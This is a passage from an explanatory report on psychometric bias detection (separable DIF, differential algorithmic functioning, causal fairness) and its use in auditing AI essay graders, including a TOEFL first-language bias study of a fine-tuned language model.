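| 2,000 | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.272 |
| 4,000 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.780 | 0.734 | 0.692 |

With 1,000 people, the BART test misses the bias about seven times out of eight, even when it uses everyone's true ability. Both the BART and causal forest tests detect the bias more often when it also grows with ability. In that case, with 60 anchors and 2,000 people, the power is 0.892 for the causal forest and 0.590 for BART.

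In simulations with no bias, the false-alarm rate should be about 0.05. With true ability and 4,000 people, the rate was 0.028 for the causal forest and 0.002 for BART. With 60 anchors, the causal forest's rate was between 0.034 and 0.048. With 30 anchors, it was 0.066 for 1,000 people, 0.074 for 2,000 and 0.046 for 4,000. The 0.074 rate is higher than chance would usually produce in 500 simulations, so the test may raise slightly too many false alarms when ability is less well measured. BART's rate never exceeded 0.006, which means its test is stricter than it needs to be and misses real biases as a result. Suk and Lyu list improving its power as future work.

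The main text and the supplement also give different sizes for the simulated bias. In the main text, the constant effect is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the varying effect adds an interaction of 0.25. The supplement has 1 and 0.5. A rough calculation from the supplement's equations favours the smaller pair. An effect of 1 would lower the chance of success by about 17 percentage points on average, and a test on 500 people should detect that more than nine times in ten. Yet the causal forest detected the bias in fewer than half of the simulations with 1,000 people. An effect of 0.5 would lower the chance of success by about 9 points, which gives a power of roughly 0.5 with 500 people and 0.8 with 1,000.

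The reported power for 1,000 people is therefore about the power expected from 500. This is probably because the step that creates determinism deletes about half of the simulated people. If Suk and Lyu counted the sample before this step, the rows of the table are actually for about 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people.

### Two questions from an online pretest

The real data come from an experiment by Bryan Keller and colleagues on 2,200 US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone took a 12-question mathematics pretest and a 24-question vocabulary pretest, which asked them to match words to definitions, according to R-universe's documentation, *A New Four-Arm Within-Study Comparison Data on Math and Vocabulary Training* (2025). Suk and Lyu checked mathematics items 8 and 10 for separable DIF and used the other ten as anchors.

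The data don't include anyone's first language. Suk and Lyu divided people into two groups by their vocabulary score, and used this division to represent language background as well as its irrelevant component, English vocabulary. They assumed no impact, so they used the causal forest. All three methods flagged both items:

| p-value | Item 8 | Item 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal forest | 0.003 | 0.012 |
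| Mantel-Haenszel | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Logistic regression | below 0.001 | 0.004 |

Suk and Lyu attribute the difference in performance to vocabulary and recommend revising both items. All three methods flag these items, and the p-values are so small that the difference probably isn't due to chance. But the claim that vocabulary is the cause comes from the assumptions, and a developer who had run only the Mantel-Haenszel check would have flagged the same two items.

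Determinism, the least believable assumption for the basketball question, holds here by construction because the group and the component are the same variable. But that leaves no group membership to split, so the study doesn't test the decomposition. It is a reasonable but ordinary observational study of whether people with larger vocabularies do better on a question than people with smaller vocabularies and the same mathematics score.

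Robins and colleagues warn that two-arm data can differ from the matching arms of a four-arm trial if the original treatment has further components that the analyst hasn't named. Language background surely has some, such as reading speed and familiarity with exam phrasing. Defining the group by vocabulary score removes them from the definition, but people with low scores may still read more slowly. If they do, reading speed becomes a confounder that the analyst has to measure.

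Schooling is another possible confounder, because adults who stayed in education longer tend to know more words and may also remember particular mathematical rules better. The data record college education only as yes or no, and household income only as above or below $40,000, so people who match on both can still have had very different schooling, which the software won't detect. *Chapter 4 HTE I*, a tutorial that covers this family of methods, uses a randomised survey experiment and says the same code should work on observational data if there is no unmeasured confounding and the groups overlap.

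Keller's team randomly assigned people to either a vocabulary session or mathematics training. Because the comparison group learned mathematics, a difference in later mathematics answers could come from either kind of teaching. The vocabulary session also covered fifty general words, which may not include any that make items 8 and 10 hard to read. A more direct experiment would give a random half of new test-takers a version of item 8 with the difficult words explained. If people with small vocabularies caught up on that version, the attribution would have much better support.

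### What ten anchor items can measure

A score on ten mathematics questions depends a lot on luck, which matters if the two vocabulary groups differ in mathematical ability. Suppose two people each get seven of the ten anchor questions right, and one belongs to a group that is better at mathematics on average. The best estimate of each person's ability lies between their score and their group's average, so the person from the stronger group is probably better at mathematics and more likely to get the next question right, even if that question is fair.

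The expected difference in true ability between two such people is

(1 − reliability) × (difference between the group averages)

where *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real ability. The figures below are rough calculations for questions like those in Suk and Lyu's simulation, with groups half a standard deviation apart:

| Anchor items | Reliability | False gap on a fair question |
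| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.66 | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 0.85 | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.8 points |

With 2,200 people and ten anchors, a false gap of 3.3 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level about a third of the time. If the groups were a full standard deviation apart, the false gap would double, and p-values like those for items 8 and 10 would not be unusual.

Suk and Lyu's assumption of no impact rules this out, but adults with large and small vocabularies probably aren't equally good at mathematics. The data are public, so anyone can compare the two groups' anchor scores. If the scores differ, the analyst should use the BART test, although it found the simulated constant bias only about a third of the time at this sample size.

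To handle error in estimated ability, Suk and Lyu suggest *multiple imputation*. The analyst draws several plausible abilities for each person, runs the test on each set and pools the results. *Biases and Power for Groups Comparison on Subjective Health Measurements* suggests how much this can help, though it compares groups' average levels rather than testing for DIF. In its simulations, the two groups had equal averages and took a ten-question test. Using a single best estimate for each person, from a model that included group membership, produced a false difference in about 21% of runs. Multiple imputation from the same model reduced this to about 6%.

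More questions reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the anchors are biased. The review *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (2026) illustrates this with a five-question test. Making the fifth question the anchor raises one group's estimated average ability by 0.8 on the log-odds scale and shifts the questions' estimated bias to compensate. The model's predicted answers stay exactly the same, so the data can't show which anchor is fair. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that biased anchors increase false alarms and reduce statistical power. Suk and Lyu's simulations don't test the effect of biased anchors, since every simulated anchor is fair.

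The ten anchors here could well be biased. If they also contain difficult words, the comparison will understate the bias in items 8 and 10, just as a bias shared by all the homeostasis questions would go undetected.

The anchors also measure more than one thing. The pretest has seven questions on general mathematical aptitude and five on simplifying expressions with exponents, so any ten of the twelve include both kinds. Two people can earn the same total, one by reasoning well and the other by remembering the exponent rules. If people with larger vocabularies are more likely to remember the rules, they will do better on an exponent question than others with the same total, however the question is worded. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* found in simulations that matching people on a score that ignores the test's structure badly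 distorts error rates.

### How many people and anchors an audit needs

An auditor of an essay grader can use the simulations to estimate roughly how many applicants the audit needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point loss in the pass rate, about 2,000 applicants should be enough if the groups are equally able. If the groups differ in ability (impact), the BART test needs slightly more than 4,000. Both figures halve if the simulated samples were really half their stated size.

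The number of applicants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 3-point loss takes nine times as many, or 18,000 and upwards of 36,000. Detecting a 20-point loss, like the one in the invented college, would take only a few hundred in the equal-ability case. An auditor who can see the grader's numerical marks should use them instead of pass or fail, because they carry more information about each essay.

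Running the grader again is easy, but marking the same 200 essays ten times each adds little information about how the grader treats applicants in general. It only gives a better estimate of how the grader treats those 200 essays. Finding thousands of applicants whose skill in argument somebody has measured without using the grader is much more difficult.

One or two human marks per applicant are a poor substitute for 30 or 60 anchor items. A separate test with many short questions on argument would be better, if its wording is simple enough not to penalise the same applicants. The auditor should also measure the suspected component, such as command of English idiom, with a different test. Before choosing a method that assumes the groups have equal ability, the auditor should check whether they do.

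## Differential algorithmic functioning: moving from test questions to algorithms

Before her work on separable DIF, Suk had already applied ordinary DIF to algorithms. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, use the example of software that recommends which children should repeat a school year. An algorithm has *differential algorithmic functioning* (DAF) if

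Pr(D=1 | W, G=g) ≠ Pr(D=1 | W, G=g′)

D is the algorithm's decision, and G is the group (A in the earlier formulas). W is the *fair attribute*, which replaces ability. It consists of facts that justify treating people differently, such as a child's earlier test results.

Unlike ability, W comes from the algorithm's input data and can combine several variables, but the analyst has to choose it. Suk and Han want subject-matter knowledge to guide the choice, but where it is lacking they let the analyst rely on the data, for example by picking the variables that most improve the algorithm's accuracy. This fallback seems like a mistake, because a child's address might predict decisions very well, and matching children on it would hide any discrimination that works through where they live.

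Machine-learning researchers already had a criterion called *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal decision rates among people with the same legitimate risk factors. Suk and Han acknowledge that DAF is a violation of this criterion. They bring in from testing the distinction between uniform and non-uniform bias, along with ways of detecting each.

### Three detection methods

The Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression checks need little change. The algorithm's decision replaces the answer to the question, and W replaces the test score.

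In the third method, the analyst trains a combination of machine-learning models to predict the decision from W alone, then subtracts each person's predicted decision from the actual one to get a *residual*. If the average residual is higher in one group, the algorithm favours or disfavours that group overall. The analyst also compares the squared residuals, which are smaller on average in a group whose decisions follow W more closely. A third statistic combines the two comparisons.

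Suk and Han simulated each pattern of bias 1,000 times, with 1,000 people in each group. The bias coefficients were 0.4 on the log-odds scale, and a constant bias of that size turns a 50% chance into about 60%. The table gives the share of simulations that each method flagged when W was continuous. The first results column is for comparing the groups' decision rates while ignoring W.

| Simulated pattern | Plain comparison | Mantel-Haenszel | Logistic regression | Residuals |
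| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Same advantage at every W | 0.945 | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| Advantage switches sides and cancels out | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Advantage varies without cancelling out | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

When the advantage cancels out, the plain comparison and Mantel-Haenszel detect bias no better than chance. An essay grader with this bias might favour English speakers when essays are strong and other applicants when they are weak, and both checks would miss it. The residual method has the smaller flaw that its squared-residual statistic, which should detect only non-uniform bias, also flagged about 10% of the simulations with a constant bias.

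These results are better than those for the causal forest, which found a larger constant bias of 0.5 in only 79% of simulations with a stated 2,000 people. The two studies simulated different data, but the gap between their results is another reason to suspect that the causal forest's samples were smaller than stated.

The simulation leaves out impact, which is a difference between the groups in the distribution of W. When there was no bias, the plain comparison flagged only 4% of runs, so the two groups must have had nearly the same distribution of W. Auditors most need to match people on W when the groups differ in it, and that is also when errors in measuring W produce false alarms, as happened with the ten anchor items.

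### Which children repeat a year

The real data cover 11,532 American children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. Suk and Han trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from 60 variables which children their schools had held back. The variables included gender, race, ethnicity and poverty. For W, they combined six kindergarten test scores in reading, mathematics and general knowledge into a single number. They varied the predicted probability at which the algorithm would hold a child back, from 0.25 to 0.50.

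The plain comparison showed unequal rates for all four group variables at every threshold. When children were matched on test scores, the results depended on the threshold. At 0.40 and below, the methods detected DAF by gender, race and ethnicity, and the regression and residual checks showed it was non-uniform. Those two checks gave different results for poverty. The residual method detected non-uniform DAF below 0.40, while logistic regression detected none at any threshold.

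Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 "can make it DAF-free", which is too strong. At a higher threshold the algorithm holds back fewer children, and the precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many it holds back. The tests may have stopped detecting a difference because too few cases were left. At 0.45, their curves still diverge somewhat for race and poverty at the low end of W, among the weakest pupils, whom the algorithm is most likely to hold back.

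The analysis also can't establish whether the algorithm's use of race caused the racial differences. Suk and Han say that DAF shows only a potential for unfairness, just as DIF does.

Checking one group variable at a time can miss a bias against a combination of groups. Suppose that, among children with the same test scores, an algorithm holds back 6% of white boys, 4% of white girls, 4% of black boys and 6% of black girls. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 5% for boys, girls, white children and black children, so separate checks for gender and race would find nothing. Suk and Han (2024), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, call this *interactive DAF* and adapt the detection methods to look for it.

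### Matching on somebody's judgement

For an essay or a job interview, the records often contain nothing like six test scores to match people on. What they do contain is another person's assessment. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias*, deal with this situation in psychology, where programs infer traits such as personality from videos or social media posts. They define *machine-learning measurement bias* as differential functioning of a trained model between subgroups. It can appear in two ways:

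- The model gives different scores to people in different groups who have the same *ground truth*, meaning the score that the model is supposed to predict.
- The model is more accurate for one group than for another.

Giving groups different scores at the same ground truth is close to DIF, with ground truth in place of ability. Unequal accuracy is a separate problem. Suppose a grader's marks are right on average for everyone, but are typically off by 3 points for English speakers and by 10 for other applicants. A good writer in the second group is then more likely to fail by chance. Tay and colleagues warn that a difference in accuracy can also be an artefact. If one group's true scores vary less, the correlation between true and predicted scores tends to be lower in that group, even if the model treats everyone alike.

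They recognise that the ground truth, which might be a personality questionnaire or an observer's rating, can itself be biased. They trace bias from the ground truth to people's behaviour, then to the features a computer extracts from that behaviour, and finally to the model's use of those features. For example, speech recognition is less precise for some dialects. If a second program rates the tone of the faulty transcript and a third uses that rating to infer personality, the error carries through to the personality estimate.

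Tay and colleagues recommend checking these stages in order, because a check on a later stage is reliable only if the analyst has dealt with the earlier ones. This makes sense, but the first step, establishing that the ground truth is fair, is also the hardest. An auditor who can't do this can't be confident in the checks on later stages.

### From examinees to graders

The following translation carries the terms of a test over to a grading audit:

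| Term | Exam question | Grading audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinee | The pupil | The person or AI system whose work the grader marks |
| Item | The question | The grader, with its instructions and the assignment |
| Ability (Θ) | Skill in algebra | Quality of the work on the construct, measured without the grader |
| Response (Y) | The pupil's answer | The grader's score |
| Irrelevant component (A_Y) | Knowing the word "tricycle" | Unidiomatic phrasing, if the construct is argument |

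An AI system can also be the examinee. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* treats humans and chatbots as two groups who answer the same questions. Because the chatbots answer the questions rather than grade them, this is ordinary DIF with an unusual group.

The main change is in who produces the response. In a test, the pupil does. In a grading audit, the grader produces it from the pupil's work:

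```
                           ┌──→ grader's score (Y)
group (A) ──→ the work ────┤
                           └──→ reference score
```

The reference score is whatever the auditor uses to estimate the quality of the work, such as the average mark from several human readers.

The graph has no arrow straight from group to score because the grader sees only the essay. Two identical essays therefore get the same mark on average, whoever wrote them. The auditor has to compare essays of equal quality, because comparing only identical ones would make any such grader look fair, however harshly it marked down odd prepositions. This means the auditor has to decide which features of the text count as quality.

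Bias can enter at any of the three arrows. Take two applicants who argue equally well, with these invented marks out of 100:

| | First language English | Other first language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill in argument | 70 | 70 |
| Quality of the argument in the essay | 70 | 66 |
| Human reference mark | 70 | 64 |
| Grader's mark | 70 | 63 |

The second applicant loses 4 points while writing, because she spends some of the exam looking for words. The AI grader then takes off 3 points for her phrasing. Human readers take off 2 points for the same phrasing, which lowers her reference mark.

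An auditor who matches essays on the reference mark will compare hers with an English speaker's essay that human readers also gave 64. If the readers and the grader both mark English speakers' arguments correctly, the grader will give that essay 64 too. It gives hers 63, so the auditor finds a bias of 1 point. The grader's actual penalty is 3 points, and the total gap between two equally skilled applicants is 7. If the human readers had taken off 5 points for phrasing, the auditor would have concluded that the grader favoured her by 2 points.

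Different people have to fix these losses. The developer can change how the grader treats phrasing, but only the college can allow more time or let applicants write in another language. Rewriting her sentences and resubmitting the essay would reveal the 3-point penalty but wouldn't recover the arguments she had no time to write.

### Who decides which paths are fair

First language influences the mark only through the essay, so someone has to decide which parts of that influence are acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) provide two terms for this in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A *resolving variable* is one that group membership influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". Choice of department could be one in the Berkeley admissions case. A *proxy* is a variable, such as a name, that group membership influences and that the analyst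 thinks should not affect the decision.

These labels lead to two default positions. Under the first, every path from group to decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, while under the second, every path is permitted unless it goes through a proxy. For example, if an auditor hasn't given essay length either label, its influence counts as unfair under the first position and fair under the second.

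Kilbertus and colleagues also show how to remove a proxy's influence. Suppose a program estimates the quality of an argument as X, but good phrasing, P, inflates the estimate:

X = αA + βP + N

N stands for everything else that affects X. If the final mark is λ_P·P + λ_X·X, changing P by one point changes the mark by λ_P + λ_X·β. The developer can make this change zero by setting λ_P = −λ_X·β. With β = 0.5 and λ_X = 1, the mark becomes X − 0.5P. An applicant whose phrasing score is 6 points lower loses 3 points in X and gets them back from the correction. Leaving phrasing out of the final formula would not help her, because X already includes its effect. The correction keeps the term αA, so any difference between the groups in argument still affects their marks. Whether it should is a moral question.

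*Counterfactual fairness* is a much stricter standard. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ fair if, for every person with features x in group a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U)=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U)=y | X=x, A=a)

U stands for unobserved background factors. To apply this to an applicant, the auditor infers her background factors from what is known about her, changes her first language in a causal model, and works out what mark she would then have received. The mark is fair if its distribution stays the same.

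One way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only information that group membership doesn't influence. An essay doesn't qualify, because first language influences both how people phrase things and how much practice they get in this sort of writing. In the invented college where the whole 20-point gap came from ability, an unbiased grader has no DIF but isn't counterfactually fair if first language caused the difference in ability. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some of the causal paths, but using one requires deciding which paths to permit.

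They also show why leaving group membership out of a model can backfire. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race. Under a linear model, an insurer that uses both race and colour can separate a preference for red cars from aggression, and its prices are counterfactually fair.

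Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it gives every group the same rate of favourable decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Whether the two standards are equivalent seems to depend on confounding. If the country where applicants grew up affects both their first language and their marks, pass rates can differ between language groups even though first language has no effect on marks. Without a common cause like this, the two standards are much closer.

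American discrimination law allows a range of positions. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe this range as extending from a ban on direct effects to a ban on all effects. Between these extremes, *business necessity* determines which indirect paths an employer may use. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that in the Berkeley admissions case, society may be at fault for steering women away from certain departments even if the university did not discriminate.

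Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the observed data can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates through other paths, so collecting more data can't settle the matter. Their proof uses two causal graphs that can produce the same data, with discrimination in only one of them. This requires some influences to be invisible in the data, which they argue happens naturally when people design predictors. The correction for phrasing above is an example, because it deliberately cancels an influence.

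*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (Cheng, 2026) compares fairness in testing with fairness in machine learning and describes testing as a chain of steps through which bias can spread. In an invited commentary, Suk largely agrees but makes two additions, one of which is a case for causal reasoning that treats ability as a resolving variable.

Her other addition is the distinction between equality and equity. Giving everyone the same test is a form of equality, while equity means trying to reduce unjust gaps in outcomes. She calls this aim a value commitment and notes that Cheng wants the field to state such commitments openly. A college could therefore have a grader with no DIF and still think it unjust that applicants with less schooling in essay writing fail more often.

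Whether a causal path counts as bias also depends on what the grader is meant to measure. A college that wants to measure argument should treat idiomatic phrasing as irrelevant, but for a publisher hiring copywriters, idiomatic phrasing is part of the construct (the skill being measured), and a penalty for lacking it would be legitimate. An audit can't begin until someone has defined the construct precisely enough to settle cases like these.

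### No published use on an AI grader

As of December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web have found no published study that applies separable DIF to an AI grader. Suk and Lyu suggest using their decomposition in research on social disparities, but they don't mention automated grading.

Related audits do not split group membership into components. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models that score essays and analyzes differential functioning. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) finds a consistent difference linked to writers' first languages but leaves open whether it reflects proficiency or bias. The cases that follow therefore apply the framework to studies whose researchers did not choose components or collect data with its assumptions in mind, so some of the measurements it needs are missing.

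## TOEFL essays: a language model that scores first-language groups differently

TOEFL is an English test for people who want to study at a university that teaches in English, and one of its tasks is a short argumentative essay. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (John Gayed, Waseda University, July 2026) audits a language model that marks these essays. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the model gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. A lower mark for unidiomatic phrasing can be legitimate here because TOEFL measures English, whereas the invented college wanted to measure argument and could treat such phrasing as irrelevant.

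### How the model marked 12,100 essays

Gayed fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, on 480 TOEFL essays on two topics, along with their human scores. The model's instructions contained the full scoring rubric, and it gave each essay a single mark between 0 and 5, in half-point steps.

The test data were TOEFL11, a public collection of essays from 2006 and 2007 on eight other topics, with 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups. According to *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013), two trained raters marked each essay from 1 to 5, and the testing organisation ETS averaged their marks if they were no more than a point apart. Otherwise it brought in a third rater. The public collection replaces these averages with three bands: low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4.0 to 5.0).

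Gayed sorted the model's marks into the same bands. The model's band matched the human band for 77.79% of the essays, and only two of the 12,100 were two bands out. The quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.702, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model put 57.6% of low essays, 84.9% of medium essays and 73.0% of high essays in the right band, so it tended to pull marks towards the middle. It did about equally well on all eight topics.

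In every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The average gap was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium essays and 0.30 for high essays. The model downgraded 48% of the Japanese speakers' high essays to medium, compared with 14% of the German speakers'. It raised 52% of the low essays by speakers of the European languages to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages. Overall agreement does not show this disparity, since it was slightly better for Japanese speakers (79.1%) than for German speakers (76.5%).

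The order of the 11 groups was nearly the same in every band, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. The offset in the table below is how far a group's marks were from the band average, in standard deviations.

| First language | Offset | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Essays in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% | 23 |
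| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% | 5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% | 50 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% | 56 |

Gayed checked whether the model favoured the groups with the most training essays and found that it didn't. The correlation between offset and number of training essays was −0.43, which is not statistically significant with 11 groups. Korean and Spanish had almost the same number of essays but opposite offsets.

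This rules out a simple effect of familiarity, but the model could still have learned the offset from the training essays. If the Korean speakers' essays had low human marks, for example, the model may have learned to give low marks to similar essays, and more such essays would strengthen that tendency. Checking this requires each language's average human mark among the 480 essays, but the audit reports only the number of essays.

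The offsets are much more closely related to how well each group did with the human raters. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the offset and the share of high essays is 0.94. Speakers of Hindi, which the audit does not classify as European, have the third-highest offset and the second-highest share of high essays. Italian speakers have a middling offset and a below-average share. The pattern is therefore better described as a split between stronger and weaker groups than as one between Europe and East Asia.

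### What a coarse band hides

A group that does well overall will probably also have more of its essays near the top of each band. Suppose the hidden human scores in the high band look like this:

| Hidden human score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | 20% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 5.0 | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 4.6 | 4.3 |

A grader that reproduces every human score exactly will score the first group 0.30 points higher within the band. An auditor who sees only the bands will find the same gap as in the high band of the TOEFL audit, even though the grader has added no bias of its own.

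Gayed acknowledges that the offset may reflect real differences in quality within the bands. The published share of essays in each band allows a rough estimate of this effect. Human raters put 7% of the European-language essays in the low band and 43% in the high band. For the East Asian languages, the figures were 15% and 22%. Bell curves that fit these shares have averages of about 3.6 and 3.1. The third column of the next table shows the gaps these curves would produce even if the model's scores matched the human scores exactly.

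Rater error adds to the gap, as chance did with the ten mathematics anchors. At the same human score, a German speaker's essay is probably a little better than a Korean speaker's, because German speakers have the higher average. The values in the last column come from the formula used for the anchors, with a reliability of 0.8 and a grader that judges quality perfectly.

| Band | Gap in the audit | Exact copy of the human scores | Perfect judge of quality |
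| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Coarse bands alone therefore explain about half the gap in the high band and almost none of it in the low band. With rater error as well, a perfectly fair grader would show between half and three-quarters of the gap that Gayed found. At a reliability of 0.6, the last column would be 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29, which is nearly the whole gap. But this model pulls marks towards the middle, which should make its gaps smaller than those of a perfect judge. Some bias probably remains, but much less than 0.3 points, and its size can't be determined from the bands.

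The strong link between offsets and group results could also come from unfair scoring. When a model cannot measure an essay's quality precisely, it can reduce its average error by moving its score towards the usual mark for essays that look similar. If it has learned that essays with Korean-sounding English tend to get low marks, it will mark down a good essay of that kind. This would be unfair to a strong Korean writer, even though it makes the model more accurate on average.

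An earlier study found something similar with a different model. Gayed, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from TOEFL11 and tested it on 880 others by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. It met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers. It rated all four low-band essays by German speakers in the test set as medium, though four is too few to mean much.

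Liu, Qi and Lu compared the model's average mark for each group with the raters' average, without splitting the essays by band. A model that copied the human bands exactly would have shown no difference, so coarse bands can't explain their German result as they can part of Gayed's. Gayed takes the agreement between the two models as a sign that the cause is in the writing rather than in either model. That is reasonable, but both studies use the same essay collection and human labels, so any oddity in those labels would affect both.

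The collection has some oddities. The model made its two largest errors on essays by French speakers, which it placed in the high band and human raters had placed in the low band. Gayed read both essays and found the English competent, but each breaks off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen a different text from the one the model marked, or known something about the essays that the collection doesn't record.

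### Relevant and irrelevant parts of a first language

Some components of membership in a first-language group are easy to identify as relevant, in Suk and Lyu's sense. Years of English lessons, practice in writing arguments and time spent reading in English all raise the mark by improving the writing, and a school could change any of them.

An irrelevant component has to change the mark without changing the essay's quality. Local detail is a good candidate. An essay on the future of cars could mention traffic in Seoul or in Munich, and swapping the cities wouldn't make it better or worse. Practice on an English keyboard is another candidate, since people take the test on a computer and slow typists write less in the time available. But the human raters see the shorter essay too, so slow typing would cause a gap between the model and the raters only if the model gave more weight to length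 than the raters did.

Vocabulary was the irrelevant component in the bicycle question, but it can't be one in a TOEFL essay. A pupil could learn what "tricycle" means without getting better at algebra, but a TOEFL candidate who learns more English words gets better at what the test measures. In a writing test, vocabulary therefore violates the dismissible component conditions by definition, and adjusting for covariates can't fix that.

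The auditor could look for a narrower component that the scoring rubric doesn't count. The TOEFL rubric for this task covers how well the writer answers the question, organises and develops the essay, and uses sentence structure, vocabulary and idiom. It allows minor errors even in a top-scoring essay. Gayed suggests that error patterns, rhetorical organisation and word choice might vary with first language, and the rubric covers all three.

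Grammatical errors count under the rubric, so they can't be an irrelevant component. But the model might give some of them too much weight. Suppose a Korean speaker leaves out "the" five times, and a German speaker uses five slightly wrong words. Without these errors, both essays would get 4.5. Human raters take off 0.1 for each error of either kind, so both get 4.0. If the model takes off 0.13 for a missing article and 0.07 for a wrong word, the Korean speaker gets 3.85 and the German speaker gets 4.15, a gap of 0.30 between two essays of equal quality.

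The decomposition can't describe this bias well. Article use affects quality, so it belongs with the relevant component, but it also affects the marks of essays of equal quality, which only an irrelevant component is supposed to do. The unfairness comes from the size of the penalty, which an auditor could describe by comparing how much the model and the raters deduct for each kind of error. This comparison doesn't require splitting first language into components.

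Missing articles are unlikely to be the main cause of the offset. Japanese, Korean and Chinese have no equivalent of "the", but neither does Hindi, and Hindi speakers got higher marks than average for their band. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) suggests a broader explanation. The models it tested were strict on mechanics, perhaps because they default to "an idealized, native-speaker standard" when they have no information about the writers. This is a conjecture, since the study did not investigate why the models were strict. It also concerns models that were not fine-tuned for the task, whereas Gayed's model had learned from human marks of essays by non-native writers, which should have made it less strict.

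Organisation is a better candidate for an irrelevant component. Suppose some writers learned at school to give their reasons first and their opinion in the last paragraph. The rubric requires a clear progression of ideas, which an essay can have whether the opinion comes first or last. If the model rewards only essays that open with an opinion, it is penalising these writers for following a different convention. An hour's lesson on the expected layout would change the convention they follow, much as the session on prefixes did for the bicycle question.

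However, such a lesson might also teach candidates to plan better, which would improve their writing and violate the dismissible component conditions again. Some readers may also find an essay harder to follow when they don't know where it is going. If so, stating the opinion late is a fault under the rubric, at least for those readers. An American professor and a Korean one could disagree about this, and the auditors would need to settle the question before measuring anything.

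Under a rubric that rewards idiom, whether a word choice is a fault also depends on which English the test measures. Many Indian speakers, for example, say "discuss about", which American readers usually count as a mistake. But a penalty for Indian English is unlikely to explain much of the offset, since Hindi speakers were at +0.29 and Telugu speakers at −0.10, and both groups come mostly from India.

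The model's scores might also depend on a writer's apparent background as a whole, rather than on particular features. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested something close to this with GPT-4o on essays by American school students. The model guessed from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker, and scored the essay in a separate session. When it had identified the writers' backgrounds correctly, its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrong or was uncertain, its error was slightly smaller for non-native writers.

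The guesses were right 82% of the time on average, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six topics. The link with scoring errors is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o will tend to recognise a non-native writer when the essay contains many traces of another language, and such essays may be harder to score even if the model infers nothing about the writer. Separating the two explanations would require changing the model's inference about the writer while keeping the text the same.

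Determinism matters less here than for the exam questions, because an auditor can record where the opinion appears in each essay. She still has to account for confounding, since Korean speakers who put their opinion first may have had more English lessons than those who don't.

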